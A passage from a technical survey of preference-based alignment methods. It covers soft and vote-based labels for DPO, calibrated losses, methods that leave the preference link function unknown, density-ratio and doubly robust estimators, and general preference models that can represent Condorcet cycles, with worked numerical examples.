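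Geometric averaging still did well in experiments. PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, was trained on about 60,000 pairs of plans for everyday tasks, with soft labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. Its plans beat GPT-4's in 72% of comparisons after geometric averaging, 66% after DPO and 36% after cross-entropy on the soft labels, which the paper calls conservative DPO. The differences were smaller on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the win rates were 20%, 16% and 16% respectively. PaLM 2-L also judged these comparisons, so the test favours whichever method best fits that model's preferences.

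Cross-entropy was the best of the three at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer, yet it produced the worst plans. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* calls this an objective mismatch and illustrates it with a problem of 100 possible actions, where the labels come from a true Bradley–Terry model. Cross-entropy recovers the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy peaks at a low-reward action that was common in the training data. That policy is roughly optimal for the KL-penalised objective at β = 1, which trades off an action's reward against how common it was in the training data. Lowering β would weaken this effect, so the experiment points to a problem with the strength of the penalty more than with soft labels. Methods that exaggerate the gaps implicitly loosen that penalty.

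### How far to trust a vote share

A vote share from n independent annotators has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). With three votes and a true probability of 0.6, that is 0.28, so a share of one third is well within the expected range. A common remedy is to start from a prior belief about p and update it with the votes. *VPO* uses the Beta(c, c) distribution, which is symmetric because neither response is favoured in advance. After v votes for y and v' for y', the mean of the updated distribution is

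q = (v + c)/(v + v' + 2c),

as if each response had received c extra votes. At c = 1, the value that worked best in its tests, a vote of 15 to 14 gives 0.52 and one of 101 to 9 gives 0.91. For a unanimous vote, the implied reward gap is log(1 + n/c), which is finite for any number of votes.

| Votes | Standard error at p = 0.6 | Standard error at p = 0.8 | Soft label if unanimous, c = 1 | Implied gap |
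| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 1.79 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 3.04 |

Unlike a fixed ε, the prior lets the gap grow with the evidence. But with few votes, the fitted gap depends largely on the prior. Three unanimous votes give a gap of 3.43 at c = 0.1 and 0.26 at c = 10. If 99% of annotators really prefer y, three votes will almost always be unanimous, and at c = 1 the fitted gap will then be 1.39, compared with a true gap of 4.60.

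More pairs do not remove that error. In the earlier example, each prompt pairs a polite response with a blunt one and has one vote. Since 80% of annotators prefer the polite response, the true gap is 1.39.

| Method | Each pair has its own parameters, vote for the polite response | All pairs share one parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | infinite | 1.39 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
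| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | infinite | 1.95 |
| Cross-entropy, Beta prior with c = 1 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Geometric averaging, same prior | infinite | 4.16 |

The prior prevents extreme answers when the model can memorise each pair. But it adds bias when the model generalises across pairs, because the raw votes already average out to the right answer and the prior pulls each of them towards an even split. A language model both memorises and generalises, so no single setting of the prior suits all of its training data.

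On the Reddit comments, *VPO* raised the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against its starting point from 42% to 52% by adding vote-based labels to DPO. DPO's reward margin kept growing during the single pass through the data, but levelled off with soft labels. The votes made little difference to IPO, which already has a finite target, and its win rate went from 49% to 50%. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO's win rate rose only from 52.9% to 53.4%, well within the margin of error. Each comment's "votes" were its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one, so they did not record choices between the two comments in a pair. A Reddit reader can upvote both comments or see only one of them.

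### Ratings and judge models

Most datasets have too few votes per pair, so developers also build soft labels from graded ratings or from another model's output.

*VPO* converted GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 10 into votes by treating a rating of s as 2^s votes. Before the prior is applied, the resulting label is the logistic function of the difference in ratings times log 2. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the rating as the reward and a scale set by the base, 2. A one-point lead becomes a preference probability of 67%. It would be 73% with e as the base, and the ratings don't determine which base is right. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate on prompts from this dataset was 57% with VPO, up from 50% with DPO, but the test prompts came from the training set.

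*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get preference probabilities from a model used as a judge. A developer can ask the judge repeatedly and average its choices, ask it to state a score, or compare the probabilities it gives to the tokens for each answer. The Bradley–Terry formula can also convert an existing reward model's scores into preference probabilities, but this builds the Bradley–Terry assumption into the labels.

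None of these methods guarantees calibrated probabilities, which match how often people choose each response. Judges often give one response a probability close to 1. PaLM 2-L's labels on standard preference datasets clustered between 0.95 and 1, and the experiments on geometric averaging needed specially made pairs to get a wider spread. If a judge gives 0.95 where 70% of annotators would agree, the cross-entropy target for the gap is 2.94 instead of 0.85, which is finite but more than three times too large.

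*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence that how often a language-model judge picks a winner depends little on whether human annotators agree. On MultiPref, where four annotators compared each pair of responses, the judge picked a winner for 73% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 74% of those on which they disagreed. On HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, the figures were 65% and 57%. The study recorded the judge's verdicts but not its token probabilities, which might track disagreement better.

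*DPO-PRO* allows for errors in the soft label by training against an unfavourable preference probability near the estimated one. According to its abstract, this is equivalent to DPO with a penalty on confident predictions where the preference signal is weak.

### Votes against majority labels

The most direct way to test human soft labels is to train the same model twice, once on vote shares and once on majority choices. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, using Bradley–Terry reward models built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, on two benchmarks.

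| Training data | Benchmark | Accuracy, vote shares | Accuracy, majority | Brier score, vote shares | Brier score, majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Lower Brier scores are better, so vote shares did better in three of the four comparisons on both measures. The difference was larger when Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward models to train a 1-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning, and scored its responses with a separate, stronger reward model. The policy's scores soon fell when its reward model had been trained on majority labels, but held up better when the reward model had been trained on vote shares. When the reward models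 were used only to pick the best of several finished responses, the two performed about equally. This supports the claim that soft labels reduce overfitting, though for separate reward models and not for DPO itself.

### What a 60% share can mean

Suppose that 60% of the votes on a pair favour y. Every annotator might find the choice hard and pick y six times out of ten, or 60% of annotators might always pick y and the rest always pick y'. If each annotator votes once, any given tally has the same probability in both cases. The loss depends only on the tally, so its minimum is also the same, at a gap of 0.41. Alternatively, everyone might prefer y, and 40% of the labels might be mistakes. Robust DPO with ε = 0.4 assumes this, and turns the same 60% into a label of 1 and an infinite gap.

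Asking the same annotators about the same pairs again would distinguish the first two cases. Annotators who choose at random with 60–40 odds would repeat their earlier choice 52% of the time, while annotators with fixed tastes would always repeat it. Linking each person's votes across different pairs would also help, since someone who likes brevity in one answer probably likes it in another.

Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement comes from differences in taste. By their criteria, annotators had diverging preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and classified the causes of disagreement, allowing several per pair. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. The researchers were judging why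 other people disagreed, and they agreed with each other only moderately (Cohen's κ of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their findings make pure noise unlikely as a general explanation, but do not show how consistently any annotator would make the same choice again.

Soft labels did not help reward models identify pairs that divide annotators. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on all the MultiPref votes instead of the majority choices, its average confidence on pairs with high agreement fell from 79% to 67%. They also tested whether the model's confidence could identify which new pairs would divide people. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.44, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on majority labels. A model that predicted both a mean and a variance for each response's reward scored 0.62.

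A reward model that gives each response a variance as well as a mean can represent disagreement with a larger variance instead of a smaller gap between means, but pairwise votes cannot determine how large the variance should be. Fang and colleagues point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. They set the scale with extra labels for whether each response meets a low and a high standard of quality. Those labels came from a strong reward model or a language-model judge, so the accuracy gains they report, such as 71.7% to 82.1% on RewardBench, may be due as much to the extra supervision as to the variance.

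Other methods assume an answer. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability using MultiPref, which records which of its 227 annotators cast each vote. Adding this to DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 36.7% to 41.1%. However, an annotator who consistently prefers short answers when most others prefer long ones could look unreliable. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that split votes reflect real differences in preference. Its method trains several reward functions so that the share scoring one response above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. A 60–40 vote becomes six reward functions against four. If the annotators were merely unsure, the ensemble would represent a division between them that does not exist.

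## Can a policy be learned when the link function is unknown?

Soft labels change the recorded votes, but DPO still uses the logistic function to turn reward gaps into probabilities. Other methods treat that function as unknown. With these methods, it is much easier to learn which response in a pair is better than to learn how far apart the rewards are.

### What a loss guarantees for one pair

Suppose a model predicts that annotators will choose y whenever y's margin over y' is positive. Its error is the share of votes it predicts wrongly. Minimising this error directly is usually intractable, so developers minimise a more convenient loss f(u), called a surrogate. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) shows when minimising the surrogate also minimises the error.

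The surrogate is calibrated if, for every preference probability p other than 1/2, the lowest achievable average loss, p·f(u) + (1−p)·f(−u), is strictly higher when the margin u is restricted to zero or the wrong sign. (This property of a loss differs from the calibration of predicted probabilities.) A convex surrogate is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope. DPO's logistic loss, SLiC's hinge loss and IPO's squared error all meet this condition.

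A kink at zero is enough to stop a convex loss from being calibrated. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals e^(−2u) for negative margins and e^(−u) for positive ones. This loss is always decreasing, but its best margin is zero for every p between 1/3 and 2/3, so a 60% majority has the same effect as an even split. A loss can also be calibrated without being convex. KTO uses 1 − σ(u), which is calibrated even though it has no best finite margin.

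Calibration also limits the error when training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. If the average loss is within 0.01 of its minimum, the share of wrong predictions is within 0.01 of its minimum for the hinge loss, 0.1 for the truncated quadratic loss and about 0.14 for the logistic loss. The hinge loss has the strongest guarantee about which side has the majority, although it ignores the size of that majority.

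A policy can be learned without knowing the link function. As long as most annotators prefer the response with the higher reward, minimizing a calibrated loss on enough data finds that response.

### Why ranking is harder

The guarantee assumes that the model can set each pair's margin freely. A model with one reward per response cannot, because A's margin over C must equal A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* (Zhang and Agarwal, 2020) discusses the same difficulty in multiclass classification, where earlier work had suggested that calibration has limited value when the set of scoring functions is restricted.

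Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, studied methods that fit a single score per item to many pairwise preferences. Finding the order that contradicts the fewest votes is NP-hard in general, so minimising most convex losses, which can be done efficiently, cannot always find it unless P = NP. They also studied an easier "low-noise" case, where if A has a net lead over B and B has one over C, A's net lead over C is at least the sum of the two. They proved that even in this case, no convex loss of the usual kind, based on score differences, always gives the right order.

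For example, suppose A beat B in all 10 comparisons, B beat C in both of theirs, and A beat C in 32 out of 52. The order A, B, C contradicts 20 votes, fewer than any other order, and the votes meet the low-noise condition. But minimizing the logistic loss puts C's reward 0.59 below A's and B's reward 1.73 below A's, so C ranks above B. B's ten losses to A lower its reward much more than its two wins over C raise it.

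Duchi and colleagues propose a linear loss with a penalty on large scores. This loss orders the items by wins minus losses. In the example, A scores 22, B −8 and C −14, which is the right order. They prove that the loss is consistent under low noise. On a dataset of film ratings, its average weighted error was about 0.46, compared with 0.48 for the hinge and logistic losses. In a later paper, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan argue that existing ranking methods make unrealistic assumptions about the available data, and propose a method that aggregates preferences.

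The votes in this example could not come from a scalar reward with any increasing link, since A beats B every time but beats C only 62% of the time. The theorem therefore leaves open whether DPO can misorder responses when a reward exists and only the link is wrong. It can, if some pairs are missing. Suppose that annotators follow Thurstone's model, with rewards of 2 for A, 1.95 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D, and that the dataset contains three kinds of comparison:

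- A beats C 84.1% of the time.
- C beats D 84.1% of the time.
- B beats D 97.4% of the time.

The logistic loss fits all three exactly. It puts A 3.34 above D and B 3.64 above D, so it ranks B first. The normal and logistic links weight one large gap differently relative to two smaller ones, and the dataset has no direct comparison of A and B. If all six pairs were equally common, DPO would rank the responses by Borda score, which puts A first under any increasing link. But preference datasets leave out nearly all possible pairs, so a wrong link can change which response comes first.

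### When the order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. They assume that a true reward exists and that annotators are more likely to choose correctly when the gap between two responses' true rewards is larger. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are special cases of this assumption. A learned reward that is any increasing function of the true one ranks responses correctly, even if it predicts the wrong preference probabilities.

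They also prove that a model that agrees closely enough with annotators' choices must agree with the true order most of the time. The bound is weak. In one case, a model that matches 99.9% of the choices must match the true order on at least 87% of pairs, minus the share of pairs on which annotators are less than about 99% accurate. The theorem does not apply to a model that matches 85% of the choices or fewer. But in Sun and colleagues' examples with normally distributed rewards, annotators choose correctly between 67% and 84% of the time, so even a model that always followed the true order could not match new choices more often than that.

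For practical use, Sun and colleagues propose dropping the pairwise structure. A developer labels each response as a winner or a loser, trains an ordinary classifier on single responses, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward. This works with off-the-shelf classifiers, including ones that are not neural networks. Sun and colleagues describe the output as the log-odds of winning a random comparison. It is therefore a transformed Borda score, and it can rank responses in the wrong order if they face different opponents.

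Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so it depends only on the order of the rewards. A policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on their spacing, because its probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). In the table, three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. The distorted reward keeps their order but raises the middle reward from 1 to 1.9.

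| Method | Best response | Middle | Worst | Average true reward | KL from reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 4, either reward | 80% | 19% | 1% | 1.79 | 0.56 |
| KL-penalised policy, true reward | 67% | 24% | 9% | 1.58 | 0.27 |
| KL-penalised policy, distorted reward | 51% | 45% | 4% | 1.47 | 0.27 |

The reference policy's average reward is 1, so at the same KL divergence the distortion reduces the improvement by about 18%. Changing β does not help, because β multiplies every gap by the same factor and the distortion has changed the ratio between the gaps.

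### Recovering the spacing without the link

Kallus asks whether preference data can determine this spacing when the link is completely unknown. He assumes that

p(y ≻ y') = Φ(r(y) − r(y')),

where Φ is some increasing function with values between 0 and 1. The goal is the policy with the highest average reward whose KL divergence from the reference stays within a fixed budget. As in DPO's derivation, the optimal policy's log-ratio margin h satisfies r(y) − r(y') = βh for some β. Substituting this gives

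p(y ≻ y') = Φ(βh) = Ψ(h), where Ψ(u) = Φ(βu).

Econometricians call this a single-index model. The two responses affect the choice only through one number, h, and the function Φ that turns h into a probability is unknown. DPO is the case in which Φ is the logistic function.

The data cannot determine β, because it appears only inside Ψ. If every reward doubled and the link became half as steep, annotators' choices would be the same. Fitting Ψ therefore leaves the scale of the rewards undetermined, and the KL budget sets it. After training, the developer multiplies all the margins by the one factor that brings the policy's KL divergence up to the budget, which requires some prompts but no more labels. For a language model, Kallus approximates the rescaled policy by mixing the trained model's next-token scores with the reference model's.

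Ratios between reward gaps can still be learned without knowing the link, because gaps add up. Suppose A beats B exactly as often as B beats C. Under any strictly increasing link, the two gaps must be equal, so A leads C by twice as much as it leads B. The true rewards in the table have equal gaps, while the distorted ones would make the preference for A over B much weaker than the preference for B over C. A developer with enough votes could therefore rule out the distortion.

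Comparisons among three responses are usually not enough to determine the relative sizes of the reward gaps between them. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time, the data show only that the gap between A and B is smaller than the gap between B and C. It could be nearly as large or close to zero. Comparing responses with gaps of many sizes narrows the range.

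In the limit, let m be an increasing function that turns one set of margins into another that explains the same choices. Both sets add up along every chain of responses, so

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

The only increasing functions that satisfy this for all u and v multiply their input by a constant, which the KL budget fixes. Kallus's theorem requires that for every margin u and every small margin v, some prompt has three responses with those margins, and that annotators might compare any two of the three. Most datasets have only one pair of responses per prompt, so in practice the ratios depend on how the model generalises across prompts.

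All of this requires the same link for every prompt and every pair, so like Bradley–Terry it assumes that choices are equally noisy for all responses. If the only assumption is that most annotators prefer the response with the higher reward, any two policies whose margins have the same signs fit equally well, and for a flexible model the data no longer determine the margins' sizes. Kallus points out that DPO's objective can be read as a logistic surrogate for this weaker goal of getting the signs right.

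### Three estimators

Kallus proposes three ways to fit the policy. The profiled version, PSPO, finds the increasing link that best fits the recorded choices for each candidate policy, then picks the policy with the highest likelihood. An algorithm for fitting increasing curves finds that link exactly. PSPO converges to the right policy as data accumulate, but Kallus does not prove how fast, and PSPO's loss surface is rough.

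OSPO, the orthogonalised version, estimates the link by averaging the votes on comparisons with similar margins, then uses the resulting curve as the link in an ordinary likelihood. Its main advantage is that a moderately accurate curve is enough, because errors in the curve enter the bound on the policy's error only as products of small terms. However, a policy and its exact opposite fit this objective equally well, so the developer has to check the sign afterwards by testing whether larger margins go with more votes.

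RSPO, the ranking version, learns a policy without estimating the link function. It takes one comparison that the first-listed response won and another that the second-listed response won, and checks whether the margin in favour of the first-listed response is larger in the first comparison. Training maximises how often this is true. Comparing margins with one another uses information about their sizes, which checking only the sign of each margin would ignore.

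For simple policy classes, the error bounds for OSPO and RSPO both shrink roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. For one richer class that Kallus analyzes, they shrink roughly as n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for OSPO and about 4,000 times as much for RSPO. The bounds also require the link to keep rising at some minimum rate over the whole range of margins. If agreement levels off at 100% beyond a certain margin, the votes can't be used to tell larger margins apart.

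Leaving the link unknown also does not solve the problem of too few votes. If a flexible policy ranks every recorded pair correctly, PSPO can fit a link that jumps from 0 to 1 at a margin of zero, which gives a perfect likelihood. Larger margins then do not improve the fit, so the loss does not push them towards infinity the way DPO's loss does. But any other policy that ranks all the pairs correctly fits just as well, whatever the ratios between its margins.

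RSPO's objective is a step function, so in practice Kallus replaces it with a logistic loss on pairs of comparisons. If h_i and h_j are the margins of the chosen responses in two comparisons, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−(h_i + h_j))).

Kallus calls this logistic version pairs-of-pairs DPO. Its surrogate loss reintroduces the logistic link. If the margin for each pair of responses could be set freely, the loss would be lowest when every margin equals the log-odds of its preference probability, which is also DPO's optimum at β = 1. The two methods can differ only when shared rewards or parameters prevent this fit. Kallus warns that his theorem about RSPO does not apply to it. Known results on calibrated ranking losses can supply a guarantee, but in the worst case, a surrogate loss within 0.0001 of its minimum ensures only that the policy error is at most on the order of 0.1.

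### Tests with a changing link

Kallus tested the methods on simulated annotators whose link function is the average of two logistic curves, shifted in opposite directions by an amount s. At s = 0, the link is a single logistic curve, and a reward gap of 0.5 gives a preference probability of 88%. At s = 1.5, the annotators barely notice small differences but still largely agree about big ones, with a gap of 0.5 giving only 51% and a gap of 2 giving 94%.

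In the first experiment, a small neural network chose among ten actions after training on 1,000 comparisons, and Kallus repeated the test 1,000 times. All the methods did well at s = 0. As s rose, the average rewards of DPO and pairs-of-pairs DPO fell, though pairs-of-pairs DPO was somewhat robust at small values of s. PSPO's reward stayed roughly flat but was never the highest. OSPO had the highest reward throughout.

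The second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on comparisons for 5,000 prompts, with another model's scores as the true reward. DPO again got worse as the link moved away from the logistic, and the three alternatives were more robust. Here pairs-of-pairs DPO was the most stable, while OSPO and PSPO were noisier. The experiment had only four repetitions, and Kallus describes the results as qualitative. Both experiments generate every choice from a scalar reward with one link for all pairs. They show that the methods tolerate a wrong guess about the link's shape, but they provide no evidence that human choices have such a link.

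The theory also assumes that the compared responses cover what the reference policy would produce, which is true if the developer samples both responses from it. It further assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy. If it can't, the three estimators may each converge to a different policy, and the theorems no longer guarantee that any of these policies is close to the optimum.

### Estimating density ratios

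Higuchi and Suzuki's *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) avoids the link function by changing the goal to matching the distribution of preferred responses. Like KTO, it learns from single responses labeled good or bad. DPO, KTO and RLHF in effect estimate the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) through a model of preferences or a reward. This method estimates the ratio directly, using statistical techniques for comparing two distributions. It guarantees that the policy converges to the target distribution as the number of labels grows, whether or not annotators follow Bradley–Terry, prospect theory or any other model of choice.

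That guarantee is so general because the target requires no reward. Suppose that three responses are equally common in the data and that annotators call them good 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. They then make up 60%, 33% and 7% of the responses labelled good, so a policy that matches this distribution still gives the worst response 7% of the time. The target has no penalty weight that a developer could lower to make that response rarer. It also depends on how often each response appears in the dataset, since doubling a response's samples doubles its weight in the target.

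If the labels come from comparisons, a response's share of good labels is its Borda score B, and the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers is B/(1 − B). Sun and colleagues' classifier estimates the logarithm of this ratio. This logarithm is the true reward under Pukdee and colleagues' condition for Bradley–Terry, but otherwise it is only a function of the Borda score.

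Density ratios can also be unstable, because they become very large wherever the denominator is close to zero. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the ordinary ratio with a relative one, whose denominator is a mixture of the two distributions. If the mixture gives the numerator's distribution a weight of 10%, the ratio cannot exceed 10. The method keeps the consistency guarantee.

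*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* cites cyclic preferences as a reason to avoid Bradley–Terry, but labels on single responses cannot record a cycle. In the earlier cycle of 90% preferences, if all pairs are equally common, the winners have the same distribution as all responses. The method therefore learns nothing from the cycle, although it makes no false assumption about it.

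### Two chances to be right

In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) present an algorithm that combines a model of preferences with the reference policy and is consistent if either one is correct. They report that it performs better and more robustly than leading alternatives.

Doubly robust estimators usually start with a model's prediction and add a correction based on the model's errors. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a policy that always answers y would beat some fixed response. The true rate is 80%, but the preference model predicts 60%. In data from a reference policy that gives y 20% of the time, the model underestimates y's win rate by 20 percentage points. The correction weights each response by how many times more often the new policy gives it than the reference policy does, so each appearance of y has a weight of 1/0.2 =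 5. The average correction is 0.2 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.2, which raises the estimate to 80%.

If the developer wrongly believes that the reference policy gives y 40% of the time, the weight is only 2.5 and the estimate is 70%. If the preference model had been right, its errors would have averaged zero, so the wrong weight would not have biased the estimate. When both the preference model and the weight are wrong, the remaining error is the product of their errors. Here, an error of 0.2 in the preference model times a 50% error in the weight gives 0.1.

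A developer who sampled the compared responses from their own model knows the reference policy exactly, and in that case consistency requires no assumption about the link function or a scalar reward. A developer using a public dataset, whose responses often come from several other models, has to estimate the probabilities of those responses and may get them badly wrong.

Weighting also depends on coverage, because no weight can correct for responses that the reference policy never produces. Rare responses are also a problem, because if the new policy makes a response e^10 times as likely as the reference policy does, a single comparison involving it has a weight of about 22,000, and a few such comparisons can determine the estimate. An accurate preference model reduces this problem by leaving smaller errors to correct, so its quality still matters in finite samples.

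## What is a general preference model, and do real preferences need one?

Most methods that leave the link function unknown still give each response a scalar reward, which cannot represent a preference cycle. A general preference model drops the reward and predicts p(y ≻ y') from both responses together, so it can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. Its value depends on how often people have preferences that a scalar reward cannot represent, and on whether developers have enough votes to fit the more flexible model.

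### Reading both responses at once

The simplest general preference model is a language model that takes the prompt and both responses as one input and predicts the winner. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions. One separates the texts with markers and adds an output layer to predict the winner. The other instructs the model to act as an expert rater and output 1 or 2, then uses the model's score for one chosen token.

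Either way, the result is a single score s(y, y'), and training minimises −log σ(s(y, y')), where y is the response the annotator chose. This is a reward model's loss with s(y, y') in place of r(y) − r(y'). Using the logistic function no longer assumes anything about annotators, because every probability strictly between 0 and 1 equals σ(s) for some s. The score of A over C also need not equal the score of A over B plus the score of B over C, as it must with a reward model.

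A language model reads from left to right, so its prediction can depend on which response comes first. Suppose it gives y a 70% chance of winning when y comes first, but gives y' a 60% chance when y' comes first, which leaves y with 40%. Zhang and colleagues note that shuffling the order during training reduces this problem but leaves the outputs highly asymmetric. Averaging the predictions from both orders removes the contradiction and gives y a 55% chance. The predictions for y and y' then add to one, a property called antisymmetry because the two scores are equal and opposite. But an average near 50% can come from a model that rates the responses equally or from one that mostly favors whichever response comes first.

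Comparing many responses this way takes a lot of compute. A reward model scores 64 responses in 64 runs, while a pair model needs 2,016 runs to compare every pair, or 4,032 to compare each pair in both orders.

### Responses as directions

Zhang and colleagues reduce this cost with an embedding, a short list of numbers that the language model computes for each response separately. In the smallest version, y has two numbers (a, b), y' has (a', b'), and the score is

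s(y, y') = a·b' − b·a'.

Swapping the responses flips the sign of the score, so the model is antisymmetric by construction. A response compared with itself scores zero, which means an even preference. For larger embeddings, the score is a sum of several terms of this form, one for each pair of numbers. The language model runs once per response, and the comparisons then take little computation.

If every response has b = 1, the score is a − a', and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry with a as the reward. The model can also represent a cycle. If each embedding is an arrow of length 1, the score is the sine of the angle from y's arrow to that of y'. With A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the angle from A to B, from B to C and from C to A is 120° each time. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of 0.87, or 70% of the time. Multiplying the scores by about 2.5 raises the win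 rate to the 90% used in the earlier examples. The model includes such a multiplier, which it computes from the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an embedding with 2t numbers per response can reproduce any set of pairwise probabilities between 0 and 1 for t responses. Their trained models use between two and eight numbers, scaled to length 1, so they are less general than the theorem. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show that small embeddings cannot represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. With two numbers, each response is a point on a circle and beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it. The members of a cycle are spread too far around the circle to fit within half a turn, so no other response can beat them all. The four-response example on which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO has this pattern, with one response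 that beats three others in a cycle. Larger embeddings help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed embedding size, there is some cycle whose members cannot all be beaten by another response.

Their remedy adds a scalar reward back:

s(y, y') = r(y) − r(y') + a cyclic term.

A theorem shows that any table of log-odds splits into a part that comes from rewards and a part that averages to zero for every response. Suppose that A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. Averaging each response's log-odds against all three responses, including 0 against itself, gives rewards of 0.60 for A, 0 for B and −0.60 for C. Subtracting the reward gaps from the original log-odds leaves a pure cycle, with log-odds of 0.79 for A over B, B over C and C over A.

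The preferences in this example are not cyclic, since A beats B and C, and B beats C. Yet no reward fits them under any single increasing link, because A beats C less often than it beats B. A general preference model can therefore improve predictions even when there is no majority cycle.

### What the benchmark results measure

Zhang and colleagues tested their embedding model on preference cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They used a different criterion for each link in a cycle, so A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on truthfulness, and C beat A on helpfulness. The four resulting datasets had 216 to 363 items each. The embedding model predicted 100% of the choices in each dataset, and a Bradley–Terry reward model predicted between 50% and 63%. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three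 choices in a three-way cycle, so no reward model could have exceeded 67%.

The experiment confirms that a trained model can learn cycles, but the researchers created those cycles by changing the question between pairs. They also trained the models for 50 epochs and tested them on other comparisons from the same dataset, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would perform on new prompts.

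The paper uses three UltraFeedback responses about an arts centre in Mississippi to argue that cycles can arise without a change of criterion. It argues that evaluators could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but it gives different evaluators different reasons. The ratings printed beside the responses do not support the argument either. C outscores B on three of the four criteria, and outscores A on two and ties on one, so it wins more criteria than it loses against each.

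On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the embedding model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. But each test item compares one better and one worse response to a single prompt, so a scalar reward could in principle get every item right, and the gain must come from something other than representing preferences that a scalar cannot. The extra numbers in the embedding may make the training pairs easier to fit, or the cap on scores may act as regularisation. On RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues report smaller gains from their hybrid model over both alternatives, such as 1.23% with the 2-billion-parameter model.

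### Three consistent people, one cycle

Nobody has to be inconsistent for a group's preferences to form a cycle. Suppose that three annotators rank three responses:

| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator 1 | A | B | C |
| Annotator 2 | B | C | A |
| Annotator 3 | C | A | B |

Annotator 1 ranks three responses A > B > C, annotator 2 ranks them B > C > A, and annotator 3 ranks them C > A > B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, although every annotator has a clear ranking. Social choice theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

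Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no pair of responses is tied, some reward ranks every pair as the majority does if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. Checking every set of three responses is enough to rule out cycles. In a longer cycle, if the third response beats the first, the first three form a cycle. Otherwise, dropping the second leaves a shorter cycle, and the argument repeats until a cycle of three is found.

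Three responses can be ranked in six ways. When Liu and colleagues randomly drew the share of people holding each ranking, about 6% of the draws produced a majority cycle. They also prove that with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

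Their assumptions support a narrower conclusion. Each annotator draws a ranking from the Luce model, which gives every response a positive weight. The model picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks each later response in the same way from those that remain. A random annotator therefore ranks y above y' with probability λ/(λ + λ'), where λ and λ' are their weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so a scalar reward describes the population's pairwise preferences perfectly. The cycles appear because the majorities in a panel of fixed size can differ by chance from the population's, and a long list of responses contains many close pairs where this can happen.

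### How many cycles chance produces

The same problem affects any count of cycles in a preference dataset. Suppose that Bradley–Terry holds, that A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time each, and that A therefore beats C 84% of the time. If a different annotator casts each vote, the share of such triples that look cyclic is

- 15% with one vote per pair
- 8% with the majority of three votes per pair
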